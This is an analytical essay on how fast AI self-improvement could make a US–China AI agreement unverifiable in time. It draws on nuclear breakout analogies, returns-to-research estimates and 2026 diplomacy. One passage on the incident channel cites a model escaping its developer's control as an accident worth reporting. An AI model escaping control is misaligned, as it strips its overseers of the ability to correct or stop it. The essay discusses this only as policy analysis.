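# Takeoff speed and the warning time a US–China AI agreement needs

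## Warning time and why the speed of AI progress sets it

Warning time is the time between the first credible sign that a country is breaking an arms control agreement and the point when the breach has succeeded and nobody can undo it. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, where governments negotiating over uranium enrichment wanted to know how long a state would need to make the material for a bomb, and how much of that time would pass before inspectors noticed. A similar question now arises for frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. Companies in the United States and China lead the world in building these systems. If the two governments agreed to limit that work, each would need confidence that it could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

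Warning time in an AI agreement depends heavily on the speed of progress, because AI systems can help develop better ones. A lead is the number of months by which one side reaches a given capability before the other. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow until the other side can no longer close it, and a breach that would once have taken years could succeed in months. Inspectors and governments would have less time to act, even though their own procedures would take as long as before.

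### Breakout time in nuclear agreements

Nuclear breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decided to break its commitments, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb. For uranium, the slow step is enrichment. The isotope uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium but typically around 90% of the uranium in a weapon, and centrifuges raise the share gradually. Breakout time is therefore roughly the remaining enrichment work divided by the rate at which the centrifuges do it.

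Iran's case shows roughly how the calculation works. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. Making that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Under its 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran could enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model. Assuming each does 0.9 units a year, together they do about 4,550 and would take thirteen months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The deal also let Iran keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, which would have saved some of the work, but rearranging the centrifuges for weapons-grade output would have added some time, so the estimate remains about a year.

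In an April 2015 fact sheet on the parameters of the nuclear deal with Iran, the US government put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. A month earlier, President Barack Obama had told Reuters that the United States wanted at least a year between seeing Iran try to get a weapon and Iran getting one. Obama was describing warning time, and a one-year breakout time gives a year of warning only if inspectors notice the breach at once. At the known enrichment plants, inspectors would have noticed a breach almost at once, because Iran accepted daily visits on request and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. They might have taken much longer to detect one at a secret plant.

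In an NPR interview that April, Obama also conceded that from about the deal's thirteenth year, Iran might have centrifuges advanced enough to cut breakout time almost to zero. A bomb would need as much uranium as before, but the centrifuges would enrich it much faster. The United States left the deal in 2018, long before that point.

The IAEA applies the same reasoning to its routine inspections everywhere. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001 edition) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb. It also estimates the "conversion time" a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes seven to ten days if it is already metal, and one to three weeks if it is in a pure compound. Material in spent reactor fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched or natural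 uranium takes three to twelve months. The agency's inspection goals follow the same order. It aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year.

Unless it has grounds to rule out secret facilities, the IAEA assumes that a cheating state has already built and tested everything except the nuclear material. Even so, its goals for detection time are at or beyond the upper end of the time needed to convert that material into weapon parts. A state that took highly enriched metal the day after an inspection could have weapon parts before the inspectors came back. The model agreement behind these inspections, which the IAEA published in 1972, is meant to ensure timely detection and relies on the risk of early detection to deter cheating. It reserves no time for a response.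 An AI agreement that spaced its inspections about as far apart as the time a breach takes would also leave no time to respond.

### The warning-time condition

An AI agreement would have no single object like a bomb to guard against. The nearest equivalent is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that the rival can no longer resist or catch up. Breakout, for AI, means breaking the agreement in order to reach such an advantage before the other side can respond. Breakout time runs from the start of the breach to the point at which the advantage becomes irreversible. Detection time runs from the same start to the first credible alert on the other side, and warning time is whatever remains after subtracting it. Response time is how long the other side needs to confirm the alert, decide what to do, and carry out a countermeasure that works. The agreement protects its parties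 only if

breakout time − detection time ≥ response time.

Response time includes the time a response takes to work. If a government announces sanctions in month five and they take another year to slow the cheater down, the response is not complete until that year has passed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a breach would take twelve months to succeed, the other side would notice after three, and an effective response would take six. Warning time is then nine months, three more than the response needs. Now suppose AI progress is faster and everything else stays the same.

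| Pace of progress | Breakout time | Warning time | Margin over a 6-month response | Latest alert that would still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 9 months | +3 months | Month 6 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | 5 months | −1 month | Month 2 |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3 months | −3 months | The first day |
| Three times as fast | 4 months | 1 month | −5 months | None |

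Doubling the pace of AI progress halves breakout time but removes two-thirds of the warning, because detection still takes three months. At twice the assumed pace, the alert would have to come on the day the breach began, and at three times the pace even immediate detection would be too late. The agreement would then need a quicker response, or limits that kept the parties further from completing a breakout. AI might well help analysts read satellite images or sift intelligence sooner, but it seems less likely to shorten consultations between allies in the same proportion.

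The example treats each quantity as one number, but in practice each is a range. An agreement has to hold even when breakout is short and detection is slow, because a deliberate cheat would try to arrange both.

A cheater could also choose how to break the agreement. One way is a covert project, which is prohibited AI development on chips hidden from the other side. Detection may take a long time, but the hidden chips are probably few, so progress should be slower. The other way is open repudiation, which means openly leaving or defying the agreement and doing the prohibited work in declared data centres, those reported under the agreement and open to monitoring. The other side would detect this almost immediately, but the cheater could use its full computing power at once. A design that does well against one kind of breach may do badly against the other, so an agreement has to pass the test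 against both.

### What takes the place of uranium

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights, typically by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and correcting it a little each time. Specialised chips in data centres perform the huge amount of arithmetic this requires. Practitioners call this computing power compute. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total FLOP measures the size of a training run.

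Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. By Nvidia's specification, an H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Real training runs fall short of that peak. At an assumed 40% of peak, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 290 days.

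This is the same calculation as for centrifuges, with chips in place of machines and FLOP in place of enrichment work. It explains the appeal of a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which an agreement forbids or monitors training. Legislators already use such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Chips are also physical goods that inspectors can count, unlike almost everything else in AI development.

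### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity of nuclear material. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 will make the same weapon in 2030 as in 1960, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation. If better methods cut the FLOP needed for some dangerous capability by a factor of three in a year (an illustrative figure), the 290-day run on the hidden cluster would take 97 days with the same chips. A compute threshold fixed in a treaty would therefore become outdated. There is also no agreed figure for the capability that would make an advantage irreversible. That depends on what the rival has by then, how well it can defend itself and how quickly the leader can turn software into military or economic power.

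Software can also be copied, which undermines material accounting, the method nuclear inspectors rely on most. They check that the opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals what is on the shelves, and a shortfall is grounds for suspicion. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no shortfall appears. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary storage drive. A covert project could thus start from a copy of the best model its side had lawfully trained, whereas a covert uranium project that wants a head start must remove material whose absence somebody may notice. Copying also lets a rival that steals the leader's weights close much of the gap in an afternoon, so an advantage that rests on software alone may be less durable than it looks.

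The most important difference for warning time is that the rate of AI progress may change during the breach. A hall of centrifuges enriches uranium at a roughly constant rate unless someone installs more of them. An AI project that uses its own systems as researchers could get faster as they improve. If a breach requires twelve months' worth of progress at the starting pace, and the pace doubles every three months (again an assumption), the breach succeeds in a little under six months. At an alert in month three, the cheater would have done only about a third of the work but would need less than three more months to finish. An official who projected the starting pace forward would expect nearly eight more months, and one who projected the current pace would expect nearly four.

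Progress could just as well slow down, because a covert project cannot easily add chips and each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. Models of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them, differ on whether progress would speed up or slow down. But the official in the example has to choose a response before knowing which will happen, and wrongly expecting a slowdown is the mistake that cannot be corrected later.

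### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development. They have held talks, promised each other a channel for reporting incidents, and reached an understanding on human control of military AI.

The channel began as an American proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September 2026, according to Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026). China's commerce ministry counted an exchange during that month's trade consultations in the United States as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Within days, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and both governments then announced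 the incident channel and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

The two governments' texts match closely, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their small differences. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House also used "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for all AI, and said both leaders had adopted it. The Chinese text used only "AI", as did the brief official notice in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs.

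Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition in the White House fact sheet, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish what notice each side would owe the other. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, saw the same gap in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November round for which it spoke to people close to the talks. It wanted the two countries to agree on which events they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one fails to report. It also proposed a shared scale for grading risks, because governments with different ideas of a "major risk" cannot coordinate over one. A reporting deadline with a penalty would be the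 closest thing yet to a negotiated detection time.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that work on a new round of dialogue had begun and that the two governments were setting up direct channels for warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The plans included comparing methods for testing advanced models before release, but no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come and reported that no public statement had identified who would staff the channels or what would happen after an alert.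 A week later, the scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. A picture caption in that article still listed the session as scheduled for November. By early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate meeting or its results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on what the word meant. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Reuters report of the interview, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi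 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describes no mechanism for verifying this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns the use of AI in war and does not restrict which models either country trains.

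The incident channel could help a little to meet the warning-time condition by shortening response time. Two governments that can reach each other quickly may confirm or dismiss an alarm in days rather than weeks. The channel would also shorten detection time for accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, provided that the side with the accident reports it. It would not expose a deliberate breach, because the cheater would have every reason not to report one. There are also no terms to breach yet, since the two countries have not agreed on a compute threshold or a list of declared sites.

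Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks doing so would help China catch up, Sedensky reported. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned against letting the dialogue move toward global governance, as quoted by Stan. Bessent, in an interview about military AI, called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

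## Estimating how fast AI could speed up its own development

AI companies already use their models to write code, design experiments and prepare training data for the next models. If AI did all of this work, each improvement in AI would add to the research effort that produces the next one. Progress would then speed up or slow down depending on whether the extra effort outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

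AI could speed up its own development through a feedback loop. A developer sets many copies of its best model to work on AI research, and they find better algorithms, better training data or ways to run a model with less compute. The developer uses these improvements to train a more capable model or to run more copies on the same chips. The larger or more capable AI workforce then looks for the next round of improvements, which are harder to find because the easy ones are gone.

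Researchers use "software" to mean everything in AI development except the chips, including data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that could improve only algorithms would therefore miss the larger source of recent gains, at least in small models.

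If the loop makes progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays the same, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Chip production and the wider economy could also feed back into AI, but those loops are slower.

### The returns parameter

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort so far, with both set to 1 at the start. Then

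S = R^r.

Once AI does the research, the amount of research effort at any time is proportional to S, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when the software is twice as good.

To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the research force is also twice as large as it was one doubling earlier. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

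2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice the size takes 1.35 times as long. If r is 1, the research needed and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs only 1.78 times as much research, so it takes 0.89 times as long as the last. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes one month.

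| r | Each doubling takes | The tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 14.5 months | 53.5 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 11 days | 6.3 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 9.2 months. Software can't become infinitely good, because there must be some limit to what a given amount of computation can do. No program could make a pocket calculator match a human expert, for example. As software approaches that limit, further improvements become harder to find and r falls.

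One simple way to include the limit is to lower r by the same amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 36 doublings away, again an illustrative figure. After six doublings r is down to 1, and the doubling time stops shrinking at about 20 days. The first ten doublings take 7.5 months instead of 6.3, and from the fourteenth onward each takes longer than the first. Even so, software improves more than 10,000-fold in the first year.

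### The case that r exceeds 1

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that r may well be above 1. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Eth and Davidson compare the growth rates of software and research effort. As long as both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software doubles every six months and effort every nine, r is 1.5. If effort instead doubles every four months, r is only about 0.67.

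Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software doubles in efficiency roughly every six months. From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The cost of running a model at a given level has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every four months in the game of Go. Among computer algorithms more broadly, close to half the families barely improved in decades. Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to the language model measurements and concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers.

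Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated r in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with the research group Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where Epoch had the best data, and adjusted it for the conditions of a software intelligence explosion.

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate: training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
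| More efficient training also yields more capable models (×2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training (×1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines arrive to open up new, easy discoveries (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits (−0.5) | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgements, and small changes to them matter. The factor of 2 for capability, for example, is a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the other steps stay the same, using 1.7 gives an r of almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 gives 1.5.

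*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts a closely related figure at about 1, based on the leading AI companies. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, while the companies' staff and experimental compute each grew about threefold. But it lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole development process. If research inputs tripled each year, those estimates would put the return between about 0.4 and 2.1.

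### Forethought's simulation

Knowing r would not be enough to determine the speed of takeoff, which also depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research and on how much improvement is still possible. Davidson and Houlden therefore ran many simulations, drawing these three parameters at random from ranges they thought plausible.

| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
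| Returns parameter r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 years | 11 years |

The initial speed-up comes from replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but people and AI systems working in parallel get in each other's way, and experiments still need chips. A simple economic model that allows for both gives a speed-up by a factor of about 15. Five AI researchers who were asked directly in a survey gave answers that implied a factor of about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

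They estimated the distance to the limits by comparing AI training with human learning. They assumed that training an AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the roughly 10^24 that a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then allowed for a further factor of between ten thousand and ten billion, because the brain learns from little data, much of it irrelevant, and must work within the physical constraints of living tissue. They called this part of the estimate a massive uncertainty.

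The simulations gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 40% chance that they would compress it into four months. For ten or more years of progress, the chances were about 20% for one year and 10% for four months. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution from growth in chips. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

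Those probabilities all assume that AI has already fully automated AI research, that nobody pauses to check the results, and that more effective compute keeps improving models as much as it has in the past. For someone who gives full automation before 2030 a 50% chance, the probability of a takeoff that fast by then is half as high. On the other hand, the simulation keeps the number of chips fixed, and that number would probably grow in an open race.

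Acceleration matters less to the one-year result than to the four-month one. Fitting six years of software improvement into one year requires only a steady pace six times the recent one, which has about a 60% chance under the assumed range, before any acceleration. Fitting it into four months would require a steady pace 18 times the recent one, which has only about a 20% chance, half the simulated figure. The most dangerous cases for an agreement, which leave only months to respond, therefore depend much more on r being above 1.

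Each doubling also changes the pace less in these simulations than in the simple formula, because they include a fourth parameter, p, for the diminishing returns to parallel work. At its median of 0.3, doubling the research force raises the pace of progress by only 23%. The exponent becomes p(1/r − 1), so when r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last instead of 11% less. The threshold stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually on either side of it.

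### Limited compute, human bottlenecks and guesswork

A million AI researchers with good ideas would still need chips to test them. If labour can substitute for chips, for instance through smaller and better-chosen experiments, research can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. If each idea needs its own large experiment, extra researchers will have to wait for chips to become available. A covert project, with few chips, would reach this limit sooner than a leading company.

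Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used changes in the mix of staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose and computation became cheaper. An elasticity above 1 means that plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, while an elasticity below 1 means that it eventually cannot.

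Their answer depended on how they measured compute. When they measured it as raw computation, the elasticity was 2.58, which allows an explosion. When they measured it as the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software advanced, which they considered fairly implausible. The results differ because frontier models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so each full-sized experiment became more expensive.

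Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from four firms and assumed that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a later estimate that suggests almost the reverse for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Davidson and Houlden reply that models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has not risen in recent years, yet progress has continued. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, also guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by only about 40%. Both points are fair, but neither shows what would happen with 900 times as much labour on the same chips.

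A related objection, harder to answer, is that new algorithms might stop helping if developers stopped adding compute, in which case past rates of progress would overstate r. According to Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, past algorithmic discoveries helped large models more than small ones. Efficiency in the main stage of training rose about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. But researchers may have found algorithms for large models because their employers wanted them, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

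People are another possible bottleneck. If they still had to do a tenth of the work at today's speed and nothing could proceed without it, even infinitely fast AI could speed up the whole process at most tenfold. Forethought's estimates assume full automation, which removes this bottleneck but leaves open how long the last tenth would take to automate. AI may also be much better at some parts of research than others, which Cunningham and colleagues say could cause growth spurts. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, efficiency doubles and then stops improving until the other process improves too.

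Training runs also slow progress, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms could shorten the runs. Davidson and Houlden tested this in a version of the simulation that used some of the software gains to speed up training. They still found that AI would probably make three years of progress in one year, but probably not ten.

A more basic problem is that the inputs are largely guesses. In the simulation, r had about a 60% chance of exceeding 1 because about 60% of the chosen range, on a logarithmic scale, lies above 1. Davidson and Houlden wrote that readers should take at most one significant figure of their results seriously. They defend the broad finding on the grounds that it held in every version they tried. But the versions share most of their guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that the guesses are right.

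This uncertainty is a reason for caution when planning an agreement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the economics paper, reviewed the main bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

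In 2026 AI had not taken over AI research and companies were still adding chips, so the evidence about r is indirect. The closest look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

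METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In the earlier example, doubling the pace meant that the first alert had to come on the day the breach began.

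The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic may have had the same boost a year later. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models seemed to drive the acceleration it saw in three of four capability measures. If this explanation is right, the speed-up was a single step and is not evidence of a feedback loop that keeps accelerating.

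Even if AI caused the speed-up, a doubling of the pace does not show that r is above 1. The doubling resembles the simulation's initial speed-up, when AI first adds to the research force. Estimating r also requires knowing how much the research effort had grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing that much faster and progress only twice as fast, returns may be lower than the historical figures suggest.

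Researchers' productivity is another indirect measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI as already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies a researcher's output has more than doubled, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

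Cunningham and colleagues took that fourfold gain at face value and tested whether the loop could already sustain itself. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the Epoch index since February 2025, so a fourfold gain means research productivity rose about 9% per point. They calculate that progress would start to accelerate on its own at about 15% per point, or roughly tenfold over 16 points. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself up to mid-2026, but they expect each point to add more as models improve.

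METR also tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. This shows that AI can take on longer pieces of research work, which brings full automation closer. The trend cannot be used to isolate r, because companies added chips, staff and AI labour over the same period. A constant doubling time, however short, is also steady exponential growth, whereas with r above 1 and everything else fixed, the doubling time would shrink.

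The most striking acceleration appears in data that OpenAI released in November on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

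Part of the contrast comes from how little scores had changed before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the steep fall reflects that backlog and will flatten out. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, has also raised the possibility that the fall is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.

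Broader capability measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested in a December follow-up that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer noted when publishing the company's own loss curve (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Learning anything about r from loss would first require separating how much of the fall came from better software and how much from more computation.

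Evidence on research judgement bears more directly on the compute bottleneck, because well-chosen experiments use fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. This weakens the claim that poor research taste will hold AI back. But it does not show how much compute the better decisions save, and r also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

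AI companies could narrow the range for r by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside these companies, how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Commercial secrecy limits what they disclose. Anthropic, for example, redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers move faster.

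## Turning a lead in months into an advantage that cannot be reversed

What a government can do with a lead in AI depends on how much better its systems are than its rival's at a given moment. Analysts usually measure the lead between the United States and China in months, but six months can mean a small or an enormous difference in capability, depending on how fast both sides are improving their systems.

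### From months to a capability gap

Suppose both sides follow the same curve, on which capability doubles every d months, and one side is L months behind. When the leader has reached 2^(t/d), the follower has reached 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing one by the other gives

capability ratio = 2^(L/d).

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lead. For a lead of six months, the formula gives these ratios:

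| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 times |

Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months, and METR estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The one-month doubling time is an illustrative figure for research done entirely by AI. Each ratio applies only to the quantity that is doubling. A country whose models can complete tasks 3.2 times as long as its rival's, for example, does not have 3.2 times the military strength.

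Six months is also roughly the current American lead. In June 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The comparison covers only released models, so it excludes any that either side has kept private.

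As long as the doubling time stays constant, even if it is short, a follower six months behind remains at the same fraction of the leader's level. When progress speeds up, more doublings fit into those six months, so the gap widens even though the follower is still six months behind. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lead is worth three points at the slower pace and seven at the faster one.

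A software intelligence explosion would widen the gap far more, though perhaps only temporarily. In the earlier example, the returns parameter starts at 1.2, the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and the limits of software are 36 doublings away. Suppose also that software doubled every six months before automation, and that the follower automates its research six months after the leader.

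| Months after the leader automates AI research | Leader's software compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 3 | 15 times |
| 6 | 230 times |
| 9 | 360 times |
| 12 | 110 times |
| 18 | 7 times |
| 24 | 2.6 times |

The lead is six months in every row. The ratio passes 100 in the sixth month and stays there for about seven months. Then the leader slows down as it approaches the limits of software, while the follower is still improving quickly, and the gap nearly closes.

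These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the diminishing returns to parallel work are as strong as in Forethought's simulation, the peak gap falls to about a hundredfold, but the gap lasts longer and is still about thirtyfold after eighteen months. In either version, the software gap eventually shrinks because both sides approach the same ceiling. To keep an advantage, the leader would have to use its software lead to gain something more lasting while the gap is wide.

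### How copying and compute change the lead

The formula treats the two sides as separate, but in practice the follower learns from the leader. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader racing ahead can speed up its competitors too. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

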